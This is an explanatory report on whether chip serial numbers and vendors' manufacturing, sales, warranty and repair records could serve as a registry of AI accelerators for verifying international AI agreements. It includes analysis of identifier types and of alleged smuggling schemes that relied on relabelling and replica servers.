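# Serial numbers, warranty registration and repair records as an inventory of AI chips

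## What it means to account for AI chips one by one

AI accelerators are processors built for training and running AI models. Nvidia's data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, and others include Google's TPUs and AMD's Instinct GPUs. A single accelerator can sell for tens of thousands of dollars, and like most equipment at that price, it carries a serial number. Its maker keeps records of its manufacture, sale and any repairs. Researchers who work on verifying compliance with AI rules have proposed a registry that lists individual accelerators with their holders and locations and is kept up to date. Inspectors would check it by visiting a random sample of the chips. The makers' records are an obvious starting point for such a registry, but they were designed for billing and after-sales service, not as evidence for a foreign government.

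### Why an agreement would need the number

The computation used to train a model is the number of chips multiplied by their speed and by how long they run. More computation has generally meant a more capable model, so proposed rules often cap it, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary steps of computer arithmetic. Nobody outside a data centre can watch these operations. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report led from Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues consider chips easier to put under verifiable controls than data or algorithms because chips are physical objects.

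*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, as well as clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence. An H100 is an Nvidia GPU that performs up to 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Sixteen H100s at full speed would take 10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about two years, to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit. About 780 H100s running at half speed would take about a month.

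Suppose a state declares what accelerators it holds and where they are, but leaves 780 H100s off the declaration. It could use them to break the treaty's central rule within weeks, even while inspectors confirmed that every declared chip was being used within the rules. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper with several RAND authors, therefore divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to verify that declared uses of large-scale computing follow the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses, whether in a hidden data centre or in a large scattered collection of chips.

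Counting buildings would be easier than counting chips, but it works only for the biggest sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of enforcement proposals, puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. The smaller a site is, the more it looks like an ordinary building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that the world has tens of thousands of data centres, that probably only a small fraction of them house AI chips, and that better methods of distributed training will likely let separate sites train a model together. It recommends tracking the chips from the factory onwards.

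### Totals and lists

Public information about the world's accelerators consists mostly of totals. An analyst can estimate how many units a chipmaker sold by dividing its revenue by an average price. If a company reports $10 billion of accelerator sales in a quarter and the average price is between $30,000 and $40,000, it sold between 250,000 and 333,000 units. If these are H100s, the difference of 83,000 is more than 5,000 times the number that the MIRI treaty would let anyone run unmonitored.

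Better data narrows the range but still leaves much unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten draw on figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch traced 15.7 million to an owning company. The other 4.5 million include 1.12 million that it attributes to China, as well as chips held by smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch can locate far fewer chips than it can trace to an owner. The facilities it has identified house about 3 million, or 15% of the total, although its search covered only large and visible sites. Estimates of smuggling are even less precise. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025), an announcement from a Washington think tank, gives a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024 alone.

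The vocabulary for keeping a list of individual chips comes from nuclear safeguards, the measures the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check whether states are turning civil nuclear material into weapons. The book inventory is the stock calculated from records by taking the last count, adding everything received since, and subtracting everything removed. The physical inventory is what people find when they count on site.

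Suppose an operator counted 10,000 accelerators in January, then received 2,000 and scrapped 300. The book inventory is 11,700. If inspectors count 11,640 and have only totals to compare, they learn that 60 are missing but not which ones. An operator who had sold 60 working units could also pass the count by replacing them with broken ones. With a list of serial numbers, inspectors can identify the missing units and detect replacements whose numbers don't match the list, so long as the numbers are genuine. This accounting is simpler than nuclear accounting in one respect. Much nuclear material is powder, liquid or gas, so measurement error makes the book and physical inventories differ slightly. Accelerators come in whole units, so a discrepancy points to a clerical mistake or a missing chip.

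Safeguards inspectors also distinguish the correctness of a declaration from its completeness. A declaration is correct if everything on it is as stated, and complete if it lists everything that exists. Inspectors can check correctness by visiting the places listed, but completeness is much harder to check because they have no reason to visit a place that isn't on the list. For example, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), the IAEA's heavy reliance on facility-based inspections contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme of the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency later began weighing a broad range of information about each state.

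Comparing totals can reveal missing chips that site visits don't. If factories have made 20.2 million accelerators and all declarations, with allowance for scrap, add up to 19 million, then 1.2 million are unaccounted for, even if site visits found no problems. The count would have to be extremely accurate, because a worldwide list that was 99.9% complete would still omit about 20,000 chips, and the violations that concern Baker and colleagues require only thousands.

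### What counts as a unit, and who handles it

Anyone compiling an inventory of AI chips must first decide what each entry represents. An accelerator goes through several levels of assembly before it reaches a data centre, and different firms handle it at each level.

| Level | Example | Firms that typically handle it |
|---|---|---|
| Packaged chip | Processor and memory in one package | Designer (Nvidia, AMD), foundry and packaging firm (mostly TSMC) |
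| Module or card | One H100 | Contract assembler working for the designer |
| Baseboard | Eight H100 modules on one HGX board | Contract assembler |
| Server | An eight-GPU HGX server | Server maker (Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte, HPE) |
| Rack | GB200 NVL72, with 72 GPUs | Server maker, then operator |

Only a few companies are at the top of this supply chain. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates packaging, and that just three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory. Many more companies sell the finished chips. Some operators buy from Nvidia and some from a server maker, as Avellar and Grunewald describe. Others buy from resellers, which are numerous, mostly small, and active all over the world. A few large distributors, including TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow, supply the resellers.

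Each time a chip is sold, the next record of it is kept by a different company. The designer may know a module's serial number and first buyer without knowing which server it went into. The operator knows the server and the rack but may never have needed to look up the serial numbers of the modules inside.

The MIRI draft shows why it matters whether an inventory counts chips or servers. Its examples of clusters that need monitoring include a single GB200 NVL72, and a group of three eight-way H100 servers in the same building. Two such servers hold exactly 16 H100s, which is within the limit. An inspector who counts servers therefore has to know how many accelerators each one contains, and a list of servers alone would not show that someone had removed a module and sold it.

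### How the registry proposal developed

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a "chip owner directory" so that inspectors can sample chips at random. Inspectors would verify rules on large training runs by having each chip occasionally save traces of the model held in its memory, then reading those traces from a random sample of chips. The sample has to be drawn from a complete list, or an owner could train on chips that inspectors never select. To build the list, monitors at the fabrication plants would count the chips produced. As chips passed from firm to firm, the latest holder would be responsible for any that went missing. When a chip reached its final owner, its unique ID would go into the directory under that owner's name. Owners would report resales and damage.

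Inspectors in this scheme first check a chip's serial number. If it matches the one they asked for, they have the right chip, and the owner has not secretly sold it. Shavit treats such numbers as largely available already, "often burned into chips" and readable physically and electronically, though he also asks chip designers to make sure nobody can alter them. He calls ownership monitoring a natural extension of existing supply-chain practices, including those behind US export controls. He concedes that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips and that governments might be unable to locate some of them.

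*Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (Fist and Grunewald, CNAS, 2023) applies the idea more narrowly. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, had no reliable way of knowing where exported chips were supposed to be. Under the paper's plan, BIS would build a registry from exporters' reports, draw chip IDs from it every two weeks, and give the owners short notice to produce those chips, perhaps by mailing them to a nearby US government office. About one chip in 2,000 would be checked each year. The plan needs no activity logs because it checks only whether the registered owner still has the chip.

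Accounting for chips one by one does require an ID that staff can read with what Fist and Grunewald describe as a simple plug-in scanner, and sellers who know which ID went to whom. ChinaTalk's *how to enforce the chip ban* also assumes that sellers would register their sales under unique IDs assigned during manufacturing. In their CNAS argument, Fist and Grunewald mention repairs only to show that inspections should be little trouble, because data centres already swap out failed chips far more often than they would need to remove chips for checks.

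*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report on policy options, is more doubtful about the identifier. It describes a registry in which producers, sellers and resellers record every transfer, so that auditors can detect diversion (the movement of chips to a holder or place other than the permitted one) and assign liability for it. But the report treats a physical unique identifier as something that manufacturers would have to add, and says it is an open question how to do so cheaply without harming the chip. One candidate is a physically unclonable function, a kind of fingerprint for a device. The report seems to contradict Shavit, probably because each has a different standard in mind. Chips already have numbers good enough for stock control, but it is harder to give them numbers that a determined owner cannot transfer to another chip.

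Scher and Thiergart, in November 2024, rely more on the owners. States would report the data centres that house AI chips, count the chips and keep a registry up to date, and inspectors would check that a random sample was present. They rate a registry of ownership and location as highly feasible within a year. They note that millions of relevant chips already exist and that, as far as they know, nobody has tracked them centrally. They would find these partly through the small number of companies that make the chips. The 2025 MIRI treaty also relies on supply-chain tracking and mandatory reporting, and adds intelligence work, power monitoring and whistleblowers, which suggests limited faith in any single set of records.

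By then the registry had become a standard component, and seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared included one. Among them were those of Baker and colleagues and of Harack and colleagues. Both of these reports focus mostly on a later problem, how to establish what a known chip is computing without exposing its owner's secrets, but their assumptions also matter for a registry. Baker and colleagues name untrusted suppliers as a severe challenge for security features built into chips, and the same suppliers provide the identifier stored in the chip. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres, so a registry that covered only the giant ones would be inadequate.

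*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) gives company records a more direct role. Manufacturers would have to report production volumes, specifications and sales records to an international body, and inspectors would compare these with factory output logs, customs papers and the purchase data of large users. Because the scheme registers volumes, it is closer to a well-audited total than to a list of units. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes registries of individual chips, modelled on nuclear material accountancy, in which each chip has an identifier and a recorded history from fabrication to destruction. It rates registries as feasible in the near term and trade data analysis as possible now.

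### Four requirements for vendor records

Most of these registries would rely on new reports that sellers and owners file because a rule requires them to. Companies compile warranty, support and repair records for their own purposes, often before any agreement gives anyone a motive to falsify them, so these records could be valuable for checking a declaration. To serve as a check, the records would have to identify each unit, follow it over time, cover all units, and be credible to a rival.

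A number identifies a unit if it belongs to one accelerator, at the level of assembly that the list uses, and stays with it. Inspectors cannot assume that both conditions hold. Avellar and Grunewald cite a 2026 US indictment alleging that the accused set out dummy servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers in place of machines already shipped to China.

A sales record shows where an accelerator was on one day, but the accelerator may work for years after that. Avellar and Grunewald make the same criticism of the licence applications and export filings that BIS holds, because these show cumulative shipments and an inspector needs a site's current inventory. Vendors would have to record resales, moves between buildings, replacements and scrapping, or at least enough of these events for somebody to notice when a declared history doesn't make sense.

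To be complete, the records would have to include every maker's products, units that went through resellers, and units sold before any agreement existed. Those older units matter most. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if states track all new production into monitored facilities, they need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. Repair records would also miss any accelerator that never fails.

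A warranty database belongs to one company, which can edit it. China would have to believe that Nvidia had left nothing out of its files on American customers, and the United States would have to believe the same of Huawei's files on Chinese customers. In discussing the software that controls a chip, Shavit worries that a chipmaker might collude with the party under inspection. He wants a directory that all sides trust, and expects that an international consortium of governments may have to run the supply-chain monitoring behind it.

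## What serial numbers identify and how labels fail

An accelerator in a data centre has several identifying numbers, and the baseboard, server and rack around it have more. Different companies assign these numbers for different purposes, such as tracing factory defects, checking which servers are under warranty, and letting software tell identical GPUs apart. The choice of number determines what a registry counts and how hard it is for an owner to deceive an inspector.

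### The identifiers, level by level

| Level | Identifier | Who assigns it | Where it is and how to read it | After a repair or a move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packaged chip | Marks on the package; a number fused into the silicon | Chip designer, foundry or packaging firm | Marks by eye, with the cooler off; fused number through the maker's tools or, for some chips, the driver | Stays with the chip for life |
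| Module or card | Serial number | Chip designer, through its contract assembler | Printed label and the module's electronics; nvidia-smi, management controller or Redfish | Goes with the module; a replacement module has a different one |
| GPU | UUID | Chip designer | Driver software such as nvidia-smi; no label | Goes with the GPU |
| Baseboard | Serial number | Chip designer, for Nvidia's HGX boards | The board's electronics; Redfish | Stays the same when a technician swaps a module |
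| Server | Serial number or "service tag" | Server maker | Label on the case; management controller | Stays the same when a technician swaps a GPU |
| Rack | Rack or chassis serial number | Nvidia or the firm that assembles the rack | Label; in some systems, nvidia-smi | Stays with the rack; a GPU that moves reports the new rack's number |

The numbers closest to the silicon are the hardest to see. Packaging firms mark a chip with a product and batch code, and chipmakers commonly give each chip an individual number during testing by setting microscopic fuses that nobody can reset. Shavit had numbers like these in mind when he treated chip IDs as largely available already. But a heat sink or cold plate covers the package of a working accelerator, and an operator has little reason to remove it. An inspector can use the fused number only if the chipmaker lets software read it.

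The module's serial number is easier to reach. In a customer guide, NVIDIA (2023) says that every Nvidia GPU has a visible label with the number and a bar code. On a card, the label is on the rear plate, near the bracket that fixes the card to the server. The module also stores the number electronically, and customers can read it with nvidia-smi, a command-line program that comes with Nvidia's driver.

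Many servers offer a second way to read GPU serial numbers, through the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer built in by the server maker for remote maintenance. The Dell, HPE and Lenovo versions can all list these numbers. Redfish, an industry-standard web interface to the BMC, returns the same information in a form that a script could collect from thousands of servers. But the NVIDIA guide warns that some servers have no BMC and that some BMCs can't list a GPU's serial number. In 2023, the guide described the Redfish feature as relatively new.

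Dell's *PowerEdge*, a support article for engineers, explains how to use a serial number to work out which GPU to pull from a server. When a customer's nvidia-smi output shows memory errors on one of ten GPUs, the engineer looks up that GPU's serial number in a report exported from the BMC, which also lists the card's slot. The UUID would work too, but Dell finds the serial number easier to search for. An inspector could use the same procedure, because it compares two readings of the same GPU, one through the operating system and one through the BMC.

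The procedure usually leaves a different GPU in that slot. The server's service tag (Dell's name for a server serial number) stays the same, so a list of servers would show no change. Whether a list of GPUs shows the change depends on how the vendor and operator record repairs.

### Two published readouts

Lenovo's *GPU problems*, a support page for its version of Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 rack, shows nvidia-smi output from March 2026 for one GPU. Several of the fields could go into a registry. The page doesn't define them, so the right-hand column is partly inference.

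| Field | Value | What it appears to identify |
|---|---|---|
| Serial Number | 1652725032738 | The module |
| GPU UUID | GPU-29255b40-4ad2-6e15-a7e2-634503314135 | The GPU |
| GPU PDI | 0xca89506c512681b3 | The GPU ("per-device identifier") |
| Board Part Number | 900-2G548-0081-000 | The model of board |
| GPU Part Number | 31C2-893-A1 | The model of chip |
| Board ID | 0x90600 | The GPU's position in the server |
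| Chassis Serial Number | 1822725187334 | The rack |
| Slot Number, Tray Index | 26, 16 | The tray's position in the rack |

Every unit of a model has the same part numbers, so they can't be used to tell two GB300s apart. But they would help catch someone who had put an expensive accelerator's serial number on a cheaper one.

The "Board ID" is probably not the identifier a registry needs. Its value, 0x90600, matches the GPU's address on the server's internal bus, which the same output gives as 9:06:00. If the number comes from that address, any GPU in the same position would report the same Board ID, and an operator could replace every GPU in the building without changing a list of Board IDs.

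The "chassis" here is almost certainly the rack, since a tray with four GPUs would not have a slot 26. An NVL72 rack has 18 compute trays and nine trays of network switches. If the slot number counts all 27 trays from one, and the tray index counts only the compute trays from zero, then tray 16 is the seventeenth compute tray. With nine switch trays below it, it would sit in slot 26, which matches the output. So each GPU in this system can report which rack it is in and where. An inspector could compare these reported locations with a declared floor plan, but they show only where the GPU is now and will change if somebody moves it.

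The serial numbers may also contain a date. The GB300's number splits into 165-27-25-032738, which could be a prefix, week 27 of 2025 and a running number. A forum user's Tesla K20Xm, from a family that Nvidia launched in November 2012, has the number 032-48-12-019985, which would be week 48 of 2012. A handful of examples can't prove the pattern, but if it holds, inspectors could question a GB300 whose number contains a 2021 date without consulting any records. The chassis number, 182-27-25-187334, fits the same pattern, which suggests that Nvidia rather than Lenovo assigned it. In that case, a rack might well have one number in Nvidia's records and another in the server maker's.

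Baseboards are more confusing. The NVIDIA guide includes sample Redfish replies for an HGX baseboard. The reply for the baseboard itself has entries for the board, the product and the chassis. The board and the product have different part numbers but the same serial number, 0321719078904, and the chassis entry is blank. A second reply, for one of the GPU modules, lists the GPU device with that same serial number and the GPU's board with no serial number.

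Nvidia probably pasted a placeholder into both samples, and a real baseboard and its modules should have different numbers. Even then, because of how the replies are laid out, a program that counted entries with serial numbers would count each baseboard twice. A program that merged all entries with the same number would count the baseboard correctly, but it would miss a GPU in data like these samples. A registry built from Redfish therefore needs to record what kind of part each number belongs to.

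### Counting a 72-GPU rack

Lenovo's page shows four GPUs in each compute tray, so the 72 GPUs in a rack fill 18 trays. Each tray works as a server and contains boards that each combine one ordinary processor with two GPUs. Each GPU consists of two pieces of silicon, called dies, in one package.

| What the list counts | In one rack | In 100 racks |
|---|---|---|
| Racks | 1 | 100 |
| Compute trays | 18 | 1,800 |
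| Boards | 36 | 3,600 |
| GPUs | 72 | 7,200 |
| GPU dies | 144 | 14,400 |

The switch trays and ordinary processors also have identifiers, so a careless import from a vendor's database could add them to the AI chip total.

Suppose an operator with 100 of these racks declares 1,800 servers. Inspectors who assume eight GPUs per server, as in an HGX machine, would calculate 14,400 GPUs, twice the real number. If they assumed ten, as in Dell's ten-GPU server, they would get 18,000. Nvidia's product names have added to the confusion. In 2025 the company announced the next generation of this rack as the NVL144, counting dies, and then went back to calling it the NVL72, although the rack had 72 GPU packages under both names.

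Counting at too high a level can hide a violation. If the registry lists only racks, somebody could take one compute tray, with its four GB300 GPUs, out of each of the 100 racks, and every entry would still match. A GB300 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, so the 400 missing GPUs would be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. That is more than the 780 H100s that could reach the MIRI draft treaty's training limit in about a month.

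Counting at the lowest level that software reports can overstate the number of GPUs. Nvidia lets operators divide a data-centre GPU into as many as seven partitions, each with its own UUID, so a script that counted every UUID could report seven accelerators where there is one. Counting serial numbers can also give the wrong total. The Tesla K80, an Nvidia card from 2014, had two GPUs on one board and a single serial number, so a list of serial numbers would have contained half as many entries as there were GPUs. Before using serial numbers as the key for GB300s, a registry would need to confirm that two GPUs on the same board report different ones. Recording the serial number and the UUID together would protect against both mistakes.

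Official documents also count equipment in different units. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, a news summary from December 2026, mentions a Taiwanese indictment alleging that 74 of 130 B300 servers entered China. These servers usually hold eight GPUs each, so 74 would contain 592. Export-control cases often give a dollar value instead, which is even harder to convert into a number of chips.

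### AMD, Huawei, Google and consumer cards

A worldwide registry would have to cover more than Nvidia. AMD's counterpart to nvidia-smi, amd-smi, reports separate serial numbers for the board and the processor. This helps inspectors, because if the registry holds both numbers and a later reading shows a registered processor on a different board, somebody has moved the chip. But AMD's chips are harder to count than Nvidia's. An MI300X contains eight compute dies, and an operator can configure it to appear to software as eight separate devices.

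Huawei's tool for its Ascend accelerators, npu-smi, likewise reports a serial number for the board and identifiers for the dies. The Ascend 910C has two dies, so an inventory could list Huawei's 384-processor system as 384 or 768 units. American inspectors would have to read these identifiers through Huawei's own software.

Google built its TPUs for its own data centres and rents out most of the computing power. A cloud customer sees a virtual machine with TPU capacity attached, but no hardware serial number. The number in a product name can refer to either processor cores or chips, so a "v5p-8" has eight cores on four chips, while a "v5litepod-8" has eight chips. Google surely keeps records of its own hardware, but most customers have no physical unit to inspect, so a registry would depend heavily on what Google reported.

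In *Nvidia gpu serial numbers*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user asks why the nvidia-smi tool returns no serial number. Another user checked output that people had posted online and found that Nvidia's GeForce gaming cards always show "N/A" in that field, while its Tesla data-centre cards and Quadro workstation cards show a number. The same user points out that many companies build GeForce cards. Unless Nvidia coordinated the numbering, two of these companies could use the same number.

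Inspectors can't ignore consumer cards. About six RTX 4090s match one H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, so about 96 would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Linking that many for a large training run is awkward because they lack the fast connections of data-centre modules, but the draft limits the computing power in a cluster. A registry could fall back on the UUID, which the driver also reports for GeForce cards, but there would be no matching label to check it against.

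### Four tests of an identifier

An identifier suitable for an inventory must be unique to one unit, last as long as the unit does, be readable by inspectors who work for neither the owner nor the maker, and be hard to copy onto a different unit.

Uniqueness is the easiest property to achieve, because a manufacturer that issued the same serial number twice would make trouble for its own warranty department. Two manufacturers could still use the same number, so a registry should store the manufacturer's name and the type of part along with it.

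A server's serial number can outlast nearly every component in the machine, including all the accelerators. When the motherboard fails, the maker's technicians normally write the old number into the new board so that the warranty continues. This is ideal for a warranty department, which needs to know which server it sold, but it is a flaw for an inventory of accelerators, because the number can stay the same after every accelerator has been replaced. It also means that people can rewrite the electronic copy of the number during ordinary repairs. A module's serial number is a better guide to which hardware is computing, and a number fused into the silicon is better still.

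How easily an outsider can read a serial number depends on what access the owner allows. Inspectors can scan the label on a server case in seconds. To see the label on a module, they usually have to ask the operator to shut the server down, pull it out and open it. If the rack is liquid-cooled, a technician has to do this. Reading the number through software is much quicker, but inspectors then need a login to the operator's machine or BMC, which few operators would want to give a foreign government. The operator could run nvidia-smi while inspectors watch the screen, but the output would come from a computer that the operator controls.

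The hardest test to pass is resistance to copying. Anyone who can read a number can also print it on another label, so making a number-only identifier easier to read also makes it easier to copy. One of the forum users asked how a manufacturer would notice a customer who moved the sticker from a working card to a dead one and claimed a replacement. Another answered that manufacturers usually have their own ways of telling genuine parts from fakes, perhaps including hidden markings. Hidden markings make copying harder only because outsiders don't know where to look. Inspectors are outsiders too, so the manufacturer would have to tell them where to look, and the markings would become less secure with each person who learned the secret.

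A device that holds a secret key avoids this dilemma, because it can prove that it has the key without revealing it. This requires cryptography built into the hardware, which many accelerators already in use don't have. For those, inspectors have to rely on the printed label and the electronic serial number.

### Operation Gatekeeper: hiding what the goods are

Two American criminal cases show how people tamper with labels when they have a strong motive. In December 2025, prosecutors announced an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Alan Hao Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 GPUs between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them.

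According to prosecutors, associates of Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York, obtained Nvidia GPUs through front buyers. These buyers falsely claimed that the GPUs were for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. The GPUs went to several American warehouses, where workers allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with ones for "Sandkyan", a company that didn't exist, and the export papers described the goods as generic computer parts. CyberScoop reports that an undercover agent watched employees do the relabelling at a warehouse in New Jersey.

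Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025, and the court set Hsu's sentencing for 18 February 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2025) accuses Gong of conspiracy and smuggling from November 2023 onwards. Prosecutors also charged Benlin Yuan, the head of an IT services company in Virginia, with conspiring to break export-control law. According to The Wire China, Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty and were to face a jury in Houston. The account of the relabelling therefore remains an allegation.

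If this account is accurate, a registry of sales would have shown these GPUs in the hands of legitimate-looking American buyers. A customs officer with a complete list of Nvidia's serial numbers would have opened the box and found no Nvidia serial number to look up. The relabelling broke the link between the module and its record by changing the sticker, the easiest part to change, and left the number in the module's electronics intact. But that number can't be read while the module is outside a server, and a customs post is unlikely to have a compatible machine to plug it into. An officer would have to recognise the hardware by sight, or notice that "computer parts" were oddly heavy or valuable. According to CyberScoop, investigators seized a shipment of GPU baseboards in Atlanta in February 2025, and its shipping information was incorrect and misclassified.

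The Justice Department also alleges that Yuan helped recruit people to inspect the mislabelled GPUs on behalf of a Hong Kong logistics company. This suggests that the customers of the alleged smuggling ring weren't willing to rely on labels either.

### The Supermicro servers: making the wrong goods look right

In the second case, labels allegedly made worthless objects look like listed equipment. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a press release from March 2026, summarises an indictment of three people connected to the American server maker Super Micro Computer (Supermicro). The accused are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder who sat on the company's board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, of its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, whom prosecutors describe as a broker and "fixer".

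According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro's servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be their end user. The servers then went to China in unmarked boxes, at least $510 million worth of them within a few weeks in April and May 2025. When Supermicro's compliance staff wanted to see the servers, the defendants allegedly had thousands of non-working replicas set up where the real ones were supposed to be. Replicas were also meant to satisfy a US Commerce Department inspection later that year. Before that inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly moved serial-number labels onto the replicas and their boxes, and a surveillance camera recorded them doing it.

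EconoTimes reports that Supermicro's team counted 2,107 servers in its August 2025 audit. If the real machines had eight GPUs each, they would have held 16,856 in total. Even if all were H100s, the oldest restricted model the indictment mentions, they could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 33 hours at half speed.

One of the three, Sun, pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The plea was part of an agreement with prosecutors. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* gives the sentencing date as 8 September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. In June, the court moved Liaw's trial to March 2027, according to Rubenfeld (2026) in *Supermicro co-founder’s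 US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*, though EconoTimes has since given the court date as 3 May 2027. Chang has not appeared in court, according to Constantin (2026) in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*.

Supermicro is not a defendant. *Supermicro promised a new CFO in December 2024* (Gerut, 2026) reports that an internal investigation found no evidence that the company's current senior managers knew of the scheme. That makes the audit more interesting as a test of labels because, on this account, the company that built the servers sent its own staff to inspect them, and they counted 2,107 fake machines.

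The audit probably failed for several reasons. The holder of the goods controlled the warehouse and knew that inspectors were coming. EconoTimes adds that, according to the indictment, one auditor was away and staying with a buyer, so the audit may have been less independent than it appeared. The most basic problem was that a label on a server's case identifies only the case, while the valuable parts are the GPU modules inside. A replica that doesn't work has no module that could report a serial number, so switching one on and running nvidia-smi would have exposed it.

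### What a label check can establish

Label checks are best at finding mismatches. If a number is missing from the registry, belongs to a different model or turns up in two buildings at once, inspectors can investigate. The checks are also cheap enough to do in bulk. Where the operator is honest, most discrepancies will be mistakes, such as a server that somebody moved without updating the list, and clearing these up makes the rest easier to investigate.

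A matching label shows only that an object with the right number on it was in a certain place at a certain time. It doesn't show that the object is an accelerator, that it works, or that it contains the modules it left the factory with.

Checking more labels doesn't fix this. Suppose a state declares 10,000 servers but has secretly sent 1,000 of them elsewhere. If it leaves 1,000 empty spaces, inspectors who look for 30 randomly chosen servers have about a 96% chance of finding at least one missing. If it fills the spaces with well-labelled replicas, the chance of discovery from labels alone is zero, even if inspectors scan all 10,000. If they instead switch on the same 30 servers and read the modules' serial numbers, the chance returns to about 96%. To avoid discovery, the state would then need replicas that produce believable electronic responses, which is much harder than moving a sticker.

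The replicas also don't alter the real servers, whose modules still have their original serial numbers in their electronics. If a new owner asks the vendor for a repair, a replacement or technical support, the vendor can compare a module's number with its sales records, provided that it recorded which modules went to which buyer.

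## Manufacturing, sales and warranty records

Several companies record an accelerator's serial number before its operator first switches it on, and most of them stop tracking the unit once they pass it on. The table shows the fields typically recorded for an H100 module that goes into an eight-GPU server and reaches its operator through a distributor, though companies differ in what they record.

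| Record | Holder | Event that creates it | Typical fields | Reason to keep it accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip test log | Chip designer, foundry, packaging firm | The chip goes through a test | Chip ID, wafer, position on the wafer, results, date | Finding the cause of defects |
| Module assembly log | Contract assembler, chip designer | The assembler builds and tests the module | Module serial number, chip ID, part numbers, factory, date | Finding other modules from a bad batch |
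| Shipment to server maker | Chip designer | The module leaves for the server maker | Module serial number, order number, buyer, delivery address | Getting paid; rejecting claims on units it never sold |
| Build record | Server maker | Workers scan the parts going into a server | Server serial number, baseboard and module serial numbers, test results | Claiming on faulty parts; recalls |
| Sales record | Server maker, then distributor | The server ships | Server serial number, buyer, address, invoice date | Getting paid; obeying export law |
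| Warranty entitlement | Server maker | Shipment or invoice | Server serial number, start and end dates, level of service | Avoiding free repairs on old machines |
| Registration | Server maker or chip designer | The customer fills in a form | Serial number, customer's name, contact details, sometimes the site | Weak; a false entry rarely costs anyone money |
| Support contract | Server maker or reseller | Purchase or renewal | Customer, serial numbers or site, response time, end date | Charging for every machine; sending technicians to the right place |

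### From the factory to the finished server

The factory logs should be close to complete, because a module doesn't normally ship until it has passed its tests. Chipmakers also have a reason to keep the logs accurate, because engineers use them to check whether modules that fail in the field share a wafer, a batch of memory or an assembly line. Customers have no say in what the logs contain. The logs end at the factory, though, so an inspector can learn from them how many modules exist but not who has them now.

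The server maker's build record is probably the most useful one for an inspector, because it lists the modules' serial numbers next to the server's. Suppose somebody finds a loose H100 module for sale in Shenzhen. Nvidia's shipment record identifies the server maker that bought it, but that company may have bought 100,000 others in the same year. The build record identifies the server the module was installed in, and the sales record identifies that server's buyer. If the server maker never scanned the modules, or deleted the record when the warranty ran out, the inspector can trace the module only as far as the server maker.

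Server makers have a good reason to scan module serial numbers, because they buy modules under one warranty and sell servers under another. When a GPU fails, they want to show the chip designer that it sold them that module. The record describes the server only as it left the factory, so if a technician later replaces a module, the record is wrong until somebody adds the repair.

### When a warranty starts

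An entitlement is a vendor's record that it owes warranty service or paid support on a particular unit or to a particular customer. When someone asks for a repair, the vendor looks up the serial number to check whether the entitlement is still valid.

Many entitlements start without any action by the customer. Dell's limited hardware warranty, for example, begins on the date of the packing slip, invoice or other sales document. This helps a registry because every server sold gets an entry, even if the buyer would rather avoid notice. But the entry is made at the time of sale, so it doesn't show whether the server ever reached the address on the invoice.

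Registration can fill in some of the missing details if the customer cooperates. Nvidia includes a subscription to its AI Enterprise software with the plug-in card version of the H100, and customers activate the subscription by giving Nvidia the card's serial number. Nvidia can then learn who is using a card that a distributor sold. A customer who doesn't want the software can skip this step, and the card will still work.

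Some honest customers don't bother to register their accelerators, but people who divert them have a reason not to, so the gaps in a registration database are not random. A more careful smuggler could have the front company register the units at the declared address, which would make the database look more complete but give the wrong location for those units.

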